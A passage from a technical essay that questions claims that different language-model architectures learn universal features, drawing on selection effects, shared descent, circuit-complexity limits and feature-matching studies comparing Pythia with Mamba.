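where l counts the updates. Only F differs. Let x̂ be the normalized version of x(l). In a typical recent transformer, F alternates between

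F = Attention(x̂) and F = W₃(σ(W₁x̂) ∘ W₂x̂).

The second of these is the feed-forward block, in a common form called SwiGLU. The W's are learned matrices, σ is a smooth nonlinearity, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Mamba uses a single function for every update:

F = W₃(σ(W₁x̂) ∘ SSM(σ(conv(W₂x̂)))),

where conv mixes in the few preceding tokens and SSM is the recurrence. So even F is partly the same. Gu and Dao point out that one can view their block as the standard SwiGLU block with an extra path for the convolution and the recurrence. Two Mamba blocks have about as many weights as one transformer layer. When Gu and Dao alternated Mamba blocks with ordinary feed-forward blocks, or with attention, performance changed only slightly.

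The other surviving architectures have the same outline. RWKV is a stack of residual blocks, each with one part that mixes information across time and another that mixes it across the entries of a vector. Fu and colleagues say they built H3 "in the same style as Transformers", with feed-forward blocks, residual connections and layer normalization.

In *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* (2021), Yu, Luo and colleagues call this shared outline a MetaFormer, meaning a transformer with the token mixer left unspecified. To see how much the mixer matters, they replaced attention with pooling, which averages each position with its neighbors and has no learned weights. One of their models classified 82.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.8% for a well-tuned vision transformer. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) reports that a MetaFormer still works reasonably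 well with random mixing or no mixing, and calls this "universality to token mixers."

Yu and colleagues conclude that the backbone is the main reason such models succeed. This is probably too strong. Their network also shrinks the image in four stages, as convolutional networks do, and the learned steps between stages mix neighboring positions. The token mixer clearly matters for language, since S4D and H3 differed by almost four points of perplexity. Similar accuracy also does not imply similar features. But the result makes it plausible that networks with different token mixers are similar partly because of the architecture around the mixer.

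Many newer models contain both kinds of mixer. Fu and colleagues had already found that H3 with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the pure transformer. Dubach (2026), in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, names Jamba and Qwen3-Next as hybrids in production use. The Integrated Intelligence's *At the base, the architecture wars are over* describes state-space models as returning in hybrids rather than replacing transformers. These last two sources are a personal blog and a newsletter, but Okpekpe and Orvieto also report that recurrent layers have returned in large industrial language models, citing Qwen.

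Some recurrent models are even more closely related to transformers because engineers build them from trained transformers, keeping most of the weights and training a recurrent layer to imitate the attention it replaces. If such a model has the same features as the original transformer, we learn very little about what training from scratch would produce.

### Descent and reinvention

In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) compare the development of deep learning to biological evolution. They treat the papers and code from each year's major conferences as a generation of a population. Algorithms vary within a generation, later ones inherit traits from earlier ones, and some traits survive better than others. For instance, the ReLU activation function spread while tanh became rarer. They argue that to explain why deep learning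 works, we need this history as well as an account of how any particular algorithm works. Over successive generations, researchers have built in biases that suit the problems they care about.

Kaznatcheev and Kording are particularly interested in where new variants come from. If an animal's heart and body developed separately, a mutation that enlarged the body would be fatal unless another mutation enlarged the heart at the same time. In real animals, the developing parts signal to each other, so one can adjust to a change in the other. Kaznatcheev and Kording call such a mechanism a deconstraint, and give software that computes gradients automatically as an example from deep learning. The shared backbone seems to work similarly. A designer can put in a new token mixer, and training will adapt the rest of the network to it. This makes new architectures much easier to invent, but most of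 them will have the same backbone.

Kaznatcheev and Kording acknowledge that the account is qualitative. They don't know what plays the role of genes, and they leave open what selective pressures benchmarks and community standards create. The design histories of H3 and Mamba partly answer the second question for recall.

If architectures resemble each other only because of common descent, their shared traits may be accidents of history. The resemblance would mean more if separate groups had arrived at the same traits independently. Spiro, another independent researcher, reports many such cases in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (April 2026). The paper lists 14 architectural traits that different groups invented three to five times each, with five inventions each for attention, normalization, gating, positional encoding and contrastive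 learning (a training method).

The meaning of these numbers depends on what counts as independent. Spiro's basic criterion is that different research groups introduced the trait in different areas of application. Under a stricter version, which also requires that the groups share no authors, attention, normalization and gating have four origins each. But three of the four areas for normalization are computer vision in general, image style and object detection, which are hardly separate fields. Neither criterion excludes cases where the later group had read the earlier group's work. Spiro acknowledges that researchers read across areas and that the counts are therefore upper bounds.

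Spiro lists four origins for gating, including recurrent language models and state-space models. But Gu and Dao write that the gates of classical recurrent networks are a special case of Mamba's selection mechanism, and that they chose its exact form because of this connection. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications in H3 from linear attention. So whichever of these state-space models counts as the origin, its designers knew about the earlier idea and said so. Spiro's own catalog of 125 named architectures also records each one's parents.

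Some of the 14 traits may well have been invented independently several times, but the inventors mostly worked with similar hardware and judged their ideas by similar benchmarks. Independent invention under those conditions suggests that a trait helps a network do well on that hardware and those benchmarks, but it doesn't show that any network able to learn the task would need the trait.

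## How can selection make networks look more alike than they are?

A selection effect is a pattern in a sample that comes from how its members were chosen. If the surviving architectures agree more closely than a wider sample of trainable ones would, the extra agreement reflects how these architectures came to be available, rather than what learning does to networks in general.

Engineers can make networks agree by selecting for the property that someone later studies. If they drop every design that fails at associative recall, all the remaining designs will be good at recall, however rare the ability was at the start. They can also do this without knowing about the property, by selecting for something else, such as speed on a GPU, that tends to accompany it. Shared descent can produce agreement without any selection. If forty teams copy the backbone of one popular model, their models will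 share whatever that backbone causes, even if it became popular by luck.

Looking at the designs engineers rejected would help show whether they selected for a property. Kaznatcheev and Kording point out that this is easier in deep learning, where conferences reject many papers each year, than in biology, where nobody can study organisms that never lived. Because selection works by elimination, they suggest that knowing which algorithms were eliminated could be more useful than knowing which survived.

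### An invented population

Suppose there are 1,000 trainable architectures, of which 100 have a residual stream. Property P holds in 90% of those 100 and in 10% of the other 900. After some years of competition, 40 designs with a residual stream and 2 without one are still in use.

| | All architectures | With P | Survivors | Survivors expected to have P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 100 | 90 | 40 | 36 |
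| No residual stream | 900 | 90 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 42 | 36.2 (86%) |

A researcher who tests all 42 survivors will find P in nearly all of them, although fewer than one in five trainable architectures have it. Nobody selected for P, but designs with a residual stream were 180 times as likely to survive as the others, and those designs tend to have P.

Selection doesn't distort how common P looks when P is equally common in both groups. If P held in 18% of each, about 18% of the survivors would have it, however harsh the filter. So a critic who points out that the architectures we study are a selected few also needs some reason to think that the filter and the property are connected.

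In principle, a researcher could correct for the filter by weighting each group by its true size. The estimate would be 0.1 times the share with P among survivors with a residual stream, plus 0.9 times the share among survivors without one. But only two survivors lack a residual stream, so their share can only be 0, ½ or 1, and the overall estimate can only be about 9%, 54% or 99%. Although this estimate is right on average, it is nearly useless in any single case. Testing more designs with a residual stream would barely improve it, but testing even ten more without one would help a lot.

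For real architectures, nobody knows how large the groups are. Biologists have a similar problem when they ask how else life might have evolved. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) lists, as one of the main obstacles, the difficulty of imagining organisms unlike the ones we know.

### Counting relatives

Unlike selection, which makes the estimate wrong, shared descent leaves fewer independent cases than the sample appears to contain. Anthropologists ran into this problem in 1889, when Tylor compared the marriage customs of about 350 peoples in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions*. More than thirty of these peoples named parents after a child, calling a man "father of Mary", for example. In 22 of them, husbands also lived with their wives' families, compared with the 11 expected by chance. Tylor wanted to infer from such figures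 that the customs depended on "causes acting over the whole range of mankind".

Francis Galton, who was in the audience, objected that peoples may also share customs because one borrowed them from another or because both descend from the same ancestors. If two customs arose together once and then spread, 22 coincidences might amount to only a few independent ones. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. One response was a sample of 186 cultures with relatively weak ties to each other.

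*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) shows that the same mistake can badly mislead biologists. In its example, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. The groups drifted apart long ago, so they happen to differ in both brain size and body size. A standard test that treats the species as 40 independent points finds a significant relationship between the two traits. But the traits are unrelated within each group, and a straight line can always be drawn through two group averages. Felsenstein calculated that the data contain closer to 3 independent points than 40.

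Choosing species at random doesn't solve the problem. If two ancestral species each gave rise to 100 nearly identical descendants, a random sample of 50 from the 200 is in effect a sample of two. Similarly, a researcher who picks language models at random from a public repository will mostly pick transformers with similar backbones.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose a researcher tests n designs, and r is the correlation between any two of them in whether they have P. The variance of the observed share is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent designs. The effective sample size is the number of independent designs that would give the same variance:

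n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 20 designs and a correlation of 0.8, n_eff is 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2. Adding more designs of the same kind hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 1.25. Even with a correlation of 0.2, the 20 designs count as about 4.

Universality claims usually rest on finding no exceptions, and correlation between designs especially weakens that kind of evidence. In a simple model, there is an 80% chance that all 20 designs inherit P, or its absence, from a single ancestor, and a 20% chance that each design gets its own independent draw. The correlation between any two designs is 0.8. If half of all architectures lack P, the chance that all 20 designs have it is about 40%, compared with about one in a million if the designs were independent. Finding P in 20 independent designs would show, at the usual 95% level, that at most about 14% of the population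 lack it, whereas finding it in the 20 correlated designs would show only that at most about 94% do.

A counterexample doesn't lose force in this way, no matter how many relatives it has.

The value of r for real architectures is unknown. We cannot estimate it from a sample in which every design has P, since a common ancestor and a true universal law would both produce perfect agreement. The correlation probably also varies a lot between properties. Felsenstein allows an exception for traits that respond at once to the current environment. Ancestry does not affect these traits, so related species can count as separate cases. Something similar may be true of the features networks learn. Unless engineers convert it from a trained transformer, a new network inherits its architecture but learns its features starting from random weights. If the data determine a feature, r could be low even among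 close relatives. The agreement would then be real, although it might reflect the shared training data more than anything about networks.

Felsenstein also proposed a remedy: analyze differences between related species instead of the species themselves. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so differences from separate pairs are independent. For networks, this would mean collecting pairs of models that differ in one component, taking the pairs from lineages as far apart as possible, and recording whether P changes within each pair. The method works best when ancestry forms a tree. Hybrids such as Jamba have parents on more than one branch, so in this respect architectures are more like Galton's cultures, which borrowed from each other, than like Felsenstein's species.

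### Limits that come with parallel training

For most properties, the link between filter and property is a guess. The clearest theoretical case for such a link concerns what networks can compute. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a set of simple gates wired together without loops, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input gets, the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and the gates can do a simple kind of counting. A threshold gate, for instance, outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1.

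Informally, TC⁰ contains the problems that one can solve in a fixed number of steps, given enough processors working in parallel. One example is working out whether a light is on after someone has flipped its switch many times, since we only need to count the flips. Counting is not enough for the problem of the five cups, where the order of the moves matters.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that transformers stay within TC⁰ assumes a fixed number of layers and a precision of at most about log n bits for each number inside the network, where n is the length of the input. The result makes intuitive sense because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each layer handles all positions at once, which also makes transformers fast to train. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore speculated that there is a general parallelism tradeoff, in which any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer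 will have similar limits. If they are right, engineers who select for fast training also unintentionally select for these limits.

The next family of architectures to pass the hardware filter fit the prediction. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* extends the proof to Mamba and to S4, an earlier state-space model. Unrolling the recurrence gives the state at position i as

h(i) = Σ_j [A(i) A(i−1) ⋯ A(j+1)] B(j) x(j),

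where j runs from 1 to i, x(j) is the input at position j, and A and B are the matrices that update the state. Long sums are in TC⁰, so everything depends on the product in brackets. In S4 every A is the same, which makes the product a power of one matrix, and such powers are in TC⁰. In Mamba each A is diagonal, so the product breaks up into separate products of ordinary numbers, which are also in TC⁰. No such shortcut is available for products of arbitrary matrices that change with the input.

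Experiments with small models were consistent with this. The researchers trained them to keep a running product in three mathematical groups, each with 60 elements, and recorded how many layers a model needed for over 90% accuracy. A simple recurrent network and a state-space model in which each token determines a full matrix both handled long sequences in all three groups with one layer. In the two groups where the order of multiplication matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

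Only one of those two groups lies outside TC⁰ (under the usual conjecture), so the theorem doesn't explain the failure on the other. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues show in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* that a k-layer state-space model with complex-valued diagonal matrices can track a group if and only if the group breaks down into a chain of k commutative pieces. The easier of the two groups needs only two pieces, which suggests that the difficulty may lie in learning the solution rather than in representing it. But Mamba's matrices are real-valued, so this result doesn't settle the question.

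Sharing a limit is also a much weaker similarity than sharing behavior. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* finds that transformers and state-space models cover different parts of TC⁰. In the group experiments, transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more. Merrill and Sabharwal add that their result applies only to long enough inputs and doesn't cover models that can read their own earlier output while generating an answer.

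The filter may also force the limit less strictly than the tradeoff implies. The state-space model with full matrices is not confined to TC⁰ and can still run in parallel, though whether it is practical for large language models remains an open question. Danieli and colleagues have since found a way to run nonlinear updates in parallel too. If designs without the limit come into wide use, networks could stop sharing it.

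### If only successful networks matter

An engineer might reply that nobody will ever use the 958 architectures that failed in the invented example. For someone who only wants to know about the survivors, 86% is the correct figure and 18% is irrelevant. A claim about only the architectures in use is legitimate, and someone who has tested all of them does not need to infer anything from a sample. Shared descent also helps with short-range prediction, because the next commercial model will probably take its backbone from current ones, and any property that the backbone causes will probably carry over.

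The engineer has to concede that P may have nothing to do with learning in general, so the 86% doesn't support a neuroscientist's hope of finding P in the brain. The figure also holds only as long as the filter stays the same. If a new kind of chip lets different designs through, P could become rare among the survivors, and we couldn't predict how rare by studying the old ones.

Surviving is also different from performing well. Suppose that 100 of the designs without a residual stream would match the survivors if they had suitable hardware and tuned learning rates, and that P is as rare among them as among the rest of their group. The good performers would then be these 100 designs and the 40 surviving residual ones, and P would hold in about 46 of the 140, or 33%. The large LSTM that Danieli and colleagues trained suggests that such neglected designs exist. So anyone who defends the claim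 by restricting it to good performers still has to show that the survivors are typical of them.

### An optimum or an inheritance?

A more ambitious reply is that we can learn what a good solution looks like from what the surviving networks have in common. If P helps a network predict text, years of selection for performance will have made P more common among the survivors. Kaznatcheev and Kording's account gives this some support. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm beats the others when performance is averaged over all possible problems. A successful algorithm therefore needs the kind of bias that researchers have built in over successive generations. On this account, an algorithm has two sources of information, its training data and the history of its design. Merrill and Sabharwal also mention that the limits of parallel architectures could be "a blessing" if they rule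 out unhelpful functions, but say they have no evidence for this.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes that many trainable architectures lack P, since selection can't make a property more common if every candidate already has it. Which architecture is best also depends on the hardware and training recipes used in the competition, as well as on language itself. To attribute P's prevalence to the task, one would have to show that P lowers the loss even when speed doesn't matter.

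Biologists make a similar inference when unrelated species evolve similar traits. In *Convergence, Adaptation and Constraint*, Losos defends the traditional view that such convergence in similar environments often results from natural selection. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould had argued that evolution would take a radically different course if we could replay the "tape of life", and many people regard convergence as evidence against this. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, Powell and Mariscal (2015) agree, but only for some cases. They separate true convergence from what they call Gouldian repetition, in which selection keeps working on the same inherited machinery, which could easily have been different.

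On separate Caribbean islands, Anolis lizards repeatedly evolved the same body forms to suit the same small habitats. This is a flawed experiment because the lizards on all the islands began with very similar ways of developing, so the repetition is weak evidence of what animals with another body plan would do. Similarly, two laboratories with no authors in common are only partly independent if both start from a transformer backbone. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015) also notes that the classic cases of repeated evolution often involve close relatives.

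Powell and Mariscal conclude that the number of repetitions means little by itself, and ask instead how specific the shared trait is, how independent its origins are, and how widespread the conditions for it are. For example, flowers specially shaped for beetle pollination evolved more than 20 times, but each time they depended on beetles existing. A trait like "some way of sensing the surroundings" is so vague that its recurrence is no surprise. "Some way of recalling earlier tokens" may be similarly vague, at least compared with a particular pair of attention heads. A regularity is also only as general as its most restrictive condition. If a property requires a residual stream, finding it in a thousand residual networks does not support a claim about networks without one.

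Powell and Mariscal's best candidate for true convergence is the image-forming eye. Camera-type eyes evolved separately in vertebrates and mollusks, among other groups. But all animals with eyes use some of the same genes to build them, including Pax-6, so a critic could call this Gouldian repetition too. They answer that a shared part undermines independence only if it causes the shared trait. Experiments that manipulate Pax-6 indicate that it triggers eye development but doesn't determine the eye's particular form.

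This also limits the case for manufactured agreement. Transformers and Mamba both have residual streams, but that alone doesn't show that the residual stream is why they agree. A critic should be able to say which shared component produces P, and ideally show that a network without that component can still learn but no longer has P.

Universality claims are harder to support than Powell and Mariscal's case against Gould. In their reading, Gould's thesis is that eyes with a distinct lens would be unlikely to appear at all in most other histories of life. A few independent origins are strong evidence against that, even though most lineages with simple eyespots never evolved such an eye. But a universality claim is about all or most of the architectures in some class, so architectures that never develop the feature count against it. If an LSTM and a transformer learn the same feature with no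 relevant part in common, the feature is probably not an accident of the transformer's backbone, but it could still be absent from most networks that learn the task.

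## Do state-space models learn what transformers learn?

Mamba has no attention heads, so general claims about neural networks that are based on transformers could easily fail for it. It is also convenient to compare with Pythia, a transformer, because open versions of the two come in similar sizes, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text. Their backbones are similar too, so a difference in what they learn probably comes from the token mixer, while a similarity could come from the backbone, the text or the task.

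### Matching features

To compare features, researchers need units that exist in both architectures, and neurons turn out to be a poor choice. When Wang and colleagues correlated the neurons in Pythia's feed-forward blocks with their nearest equivalent in Mamba, they found almost no similarity. They used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

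f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i), and x̂ = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i.

Training brings x̂ close to x while penalizing large values of f_i, so most of them are zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry is a feature with direction d_i, and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M and each of the 24 layers of Mamba-130M. As far as they knew, nobody had compared such features between a transformer and Mamba before. They ran a million tokens of web text through both models and recorded how strongly every feature fired on every token. The score of a Pythia feature i was its highest correlation with any Mamba feature j:

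ρ_i = max_j corr(f_i, f_j).

The average score for matching features between the two architectures was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between the original Pythia and a second Pythia trained from a different seed. Even two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia scored only 0.81 when matched. Roughly, then, the SAEs account for 0.19 of the shortfall from a perfect score, retraining the model for another 0.05, and changing its architecture for 0.02.

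Individual features show much the same pattern as the averages. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia. The features also appear in a similar order. A feature in layer l of Pythia usually has its best match around layer 2l of Mamba, which has twice as many layers.

Those extra layers slightly complicate the comparison. The search through Mamba covered about 590,000 candidate features, twice as many as the search through the second Pythia, and the best of a larger number of candidates tends to score higher. The effect may be small, because neighboring layers of a residual network share many features, but the gap between 0.74 and 0.76 is also small.

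The feature pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly very simple, firing on a single token such as an opening parenthesis. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from examples of text on which it fired, and found that simpler features had better matches. This makes sense, because two detectors for the same token should fire almost identically, whereas two features for a broad theme can both fire on that theme but with different strengths on particular examples. Most of the complex pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Nobody could interpret most of the features whose best match was below 0.2.

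The same thing happens between two seeds of Pythia, so complexity does not explain the small gap between architectures, but it does affect how impressive the 0.74 is. More than 30% of Pythia's features have a match above 0.95 in Mamba, and most of these are probably simple token detectors. The residual stream starts as a vector representing the current token, so an SAE might find token detectors even in a network that has learned very little. Wang and colleagues did not run the comparison on untrained networks, so their results don't show how much of the agreement comes from training.

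The same experiment with RWKV-169M gave slightly lower scores. The paper does not conclude that RWKV is less like a transformer than Mamba is, since the SAEs for RWKV may have trained less well. It also warns that SAEs recover only some of a model's features, so this method would not detect a difference between Mamba and Pythia if it were mainly in rare features that SAEs miss.

### Two conflicting figures

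Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers, but their designs give good reasons not to rely on either's number. Nagaraj reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in Pythia, and infers that interpretability methods developed for transformers will probably work on state-space models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer.

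Nagaraj compared a middle layer of Mamba-130M with a middle layer of the smaller Pythia-70M, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. A feature counted as on for a token if it fired at all, however weakly. The score for a pair of features was the Jaccard similarity,

J = (number of tokens where both are on) / (number of tokens where at least one is on).

Each Mamba feature's best score fell between 0.234 and 0.412. Nagaraj then chose 0.35 as the cut-off for "aligned" based on this range, and nearly every feature was above it. But 0.35 is not a high score, because if two features are on equally often, each is on for only about half of the tokens where the other is. Even the best-matched pair in the study, at 0.412, would overlap on less than 60% of them.

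Nearly all of the 12,288 features scored between 0.35 and 0.41, which is also odd. Given how well token detectors matched in Wang and colleagues' experiment, some features should have scored much higher. This may be because the features are on too often. Two unrelated features that are each on for half of all tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, by chance, and picking the best of 32,768 candidates would raise this further. Nagaraj does not report how often the features fire. Nagaraj acknowledges that the paper has no chance baseline and that Pythia's much larger dictionary may inflate the apparent alignment. Without a baseline, we can conclude almost nothing from the 99.98%.

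The 5% figure comes from a short appendix passage in a paper by Mohan and colleagues, which is mainly about improving Mamba by amplifying some of its activations. The passage also reports an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23 between Mamba and the transformer, but it doesn't explain how any of the three numbers was calculated. It gives no baseline for two transformers trained from different seeds, which might score just as low. The transformer was a GPT-2 Small trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, while Mamba was trained on a far larger and more varied dataset. The SAEs in this study also compressed each activation vector from 768 numbers to 230, rather than expanding it into thousands of features, so their features are much coarser than the ones Wang and colleagues matched.

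Wang and colleagues' score measures only when features fire, and features that fire on the same tokens could still have different effects on the output. In one experiment on effects, Mohan and colleagues disabled parts of each model that seemed to hold factual knowledge, then measured perplexity on fill-in-the-blank prompts about nine types of fact. Perplexity rose for all nine types in Mamba (from 40 to 231 for capital cities, for example) but fell for seven of them in the transformer.

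Mohan and colleagues take this as a sign that Mamba concentrates its knowledge in relatively few places. But if disabling the supposedly relevant parts of a transformer makes it better at recalling facts, the method probably picked the wrong parts. A more convincing experiment would disable matched features one pair at a time and check whether both models' predictions change in the same way.

### Predicting the same words

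Comparing outputs avoids most of these problems, because every language model assigns probabilities to words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models for this comparison, with six seeds each of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV. All 18 used the same tokenizer, and models with the same seed received the same text in the same order. The analysis also includes existing Pythia and GPT-2 models, and covers 1,418 model instances in total, counting each checkpoint separately.

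The researchers collected sentences from the web totaling about 78,000 words, excluding sentences that appeared in any model's training data, and recorded the log-probability each model gave to each word. They then correlated the log-probabilities of the 18 new models with each other at each stage of training. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the correlation was 0.93 or more, even between models of different architectures.

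They also tried to predict these log-probabilities without a neural network, from three simple quantities:

log p(word) ≈ b₀ + b₁ · log(frequency) + b₂ · log(5-gram probability) + b₃ · similarity.

Frequency is how common the word is in a large body of text. The 5-gram probability is how often the word follows the four words before it, with shorter sequences used where the full five-word sequence never occurs. Similarity is how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it, measured with a standard set of word vectors.

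The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ changed in the same way in every model. At first the models learned how common each word is, and the weight on frequency rose sharply. Then it fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose, and after that the changes slowed. Michaelov and colleagues also found these phases in transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in models trained on two different datasets.

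Early in training, when the weight on frequency peaked, the formula explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in log-probabilities, depending on the model. The fit later got worse, but the formula still explained at least half of the variance in every model.

The early agreement between architectures is therefore not very informative. If the formula explains 98% of the variance in two models, with the same weights in each, their correlation must be at least about 0.96, whatever else they have learned. Any model that has learned word frequencies would correlate strongly with both. Later agreement is better evidence. If the formula explained 70% of the variance in each model and the rest were unrelated, their correlation would be about 0.7. The correlation stays above 0.93 as the formula explains less, so the models must increasingly agree about things the formula leaves out.

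How far this continues is unknown. The new models have at most 169 million weights and trained on about 2 billion tokens, whereas the original Pythia models trained on 300 billion. In the large Pythia models, the formula lost the most accuracy late in training, when these models also outperformed small ones on standard benchmarks. The study included no large Mamba or RWKV models to compare with them. The test sentences also stood alone, so no model had to retrieve anything from far back in a text, the task where a fixed-size state should be at the greatest disadvantage.

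Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the largest influence on these phases, and perhaps the decisive one. Their results fit this, but they trained every model they tested on that task, so they could not check what happens with a different one.

### The same neighborhoods in a different shape

Two models can make similar predictions and still arrange their internal representations differently. At each layer, every token has one vector in the residual stream, so the vectors for a large text form a cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) studied the shape of this cloud for about 500,000 tokens. It compared a transformer with a Mamba model at two sizes, Pythia with Mamba at 1.4 billion weights and Falcon with FalconMamba at 7 billion. It also included Jamba2, a hybrid with both kinds of layer.

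One of their measures is the share of the cloud's variance that lies along its single longest direction. Another is an effective rank, which estimates how many directions the cloud really uses. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the matrix of vectors, which measure its extent in each independent direction, and p_i is σ_i divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i).

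This equals 1 when all the vectors lie along one line and rises to the full number of dimensions when they spread out evenly.

In the transformers, one direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variance, while the vectors in the Mamba models were spread much more evenly, with a higher effective rank in all but the last layers. Versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2 showed the same concentration of variance as the other transformers.

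Attention layers are very likely the cause, judging by results from Jamba2, which contains both attention and Mamba layers. After each attention layer, the effective rank dropped and the longest direction took up more of the variance. The Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed this change until the next attention layer. Because all of these layers belong to one network, with the same training data and residual stream, comparing them isolates the effect of the token mixer more cleanly than comparing two separate models could.

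The difference in shape seems to have little effect on what the vectors encode. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained small networks to compress a layer's vector through a bottleneck and reconstruct it, then put the reconstruction back into the model and measured how much its predictions changed. For a bottleneck of a given size, the predictions changed by similar amounts in Pythia and Mamba, except at Mamba's last layer, where they changed much more.

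Simple classifiers, known as probes, were also trained to read facts from the vectors, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. The probes needed about the same number of dimensions in both architectures. Removing the longest directions from the vectors also worsened the probes' performance about equally, so the transformer's dominant direction does not seem to hold extra factual knowledge. However, a probe can only show that information is present, not whether the model uses it.

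At close range, the two clouds look alike. For each of 10,000 tokens, the researchers found the 10 tokens with the most similar vectors in one model, did the same in the other, and calculated the overlap:

overlap = (1/N) Σ_i |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / 10,

where A(i) and B(i) are the neighbors of token i in the two models and N is the number of tokens. Unrelated neighborhoods would overlap by about 0.001. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report high overlap between Pythia and Mamba at matching depths. A separate measure of similarity, which they adjusted so that the transformer's longest direction would not swamp it, was high for sentences about a single type of fact and low for general text. It is as if two city maps agreed about which houses are on the same street but disagreed about where the streets are.

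This local agreement may be less significant than it seems, because the neighborhoods may partly reflect the same token detectors that matched so well in Wang and colleagues' study. In any model that keeps track of the current token, the nearest neighbors of a comma are probably other commas. The sentences about facts have a similar weakness, because their vectors come from the last token of the answer, and a question such as which continent a place is on has only a few possible answers.

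The timing is consistent with this. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that after 5,000 steps, about 4% of the way through training, Pythia's neighborhoods already matched those of the finished Mamba. The overall shape did not settle until about 25% of the way through.

### How the models recall a token

Associative recall allows a more detailed comparison, because it is simple enough for researchers to trace the steps. A model might receive

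A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

and have to answer 3, the value that followed C earlier. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models on this task and worked out where in each model the answer comes from. (The first author is Aryaman Arora. Simran Arora led the work on Based, one of the architectures in the study.)

They started by corrupting the first C, so that the model no longer had the information it needed. Then they copied a single vector from the uncorrupted run into the corrupted one, at the input to the second layer. If this restored the right answer, that vector must have contained the missing information.

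The position of the vector is informative. In a transformer with an induction circuit, the first layer copies information about each key to the position of its value, so restoring the vector at the 3 should be enough. If restoring the vector at the final C works instead, the first layer has already found the answer by itself. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval. These are the probabilities, in percent, that the largest models gave to the correct answer:

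| Model | Uncorrupted | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Attention and Based used two layers for the task, while Mamba, DeltaNet (another model with a fixed-size state) and Hyena did all of it in the first layer. H3 failed, giving the correct answer a probability of about 1%, even though its designers built it for recall. This version of the task was demanding, with 32 pairs to remember and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

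Some of the lower scores may be due to tuning. Arora and colleagues trained about 200 models across seven architectures and five sizes, which leaves about six learning rates for each combination. A search this coarse could easily miss the narrow range of learning rates that Okpekpe and Orvieto found for Mamba and Hyena. Tuning is less of a concern for the findings about mechanisms, at least in the runs that succeeded, because the results in the table are clear-cut.

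A Mamba layer mixes information between positions twice, first in its short convolution, which covers the current token and the three before it, and then in the recurrence. Arora and colleagues found that Mamba could not learn the task without the convolution or with one that covered only the current token, but a convolution over two tokens was enough. The table alone therefore doesn't establish that Mamba recalls tokens in a fundamentally different way from transformers.

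Arora and colleagues found that the convolution in the first layer was moving information about each key to the position of the next key. In the example, the convolution at the first C also covers the A and the 2 before it, so it can write the pair "A, 2" into the state. If A appears again, the recurrence can look up the 2. Nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task worked this way. They concluded that Mamba does perform induction after all, within a single layer, because one step still links the key to its value and another retrieves the value.

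Wang and colleagues had already found much the same thing in a Mamba trained on ordinary text. In random sequences of the form A B … A, replacing the state of layer 17 with the one from a corrupted sequence lowered the model's score for B by 8 to 10 points, whether the two A's were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing the state of layer 20 had a weaker effect, and the other layers mattered little. The information about A and B entered the state of layer 17 through the convolution, at the token after B.

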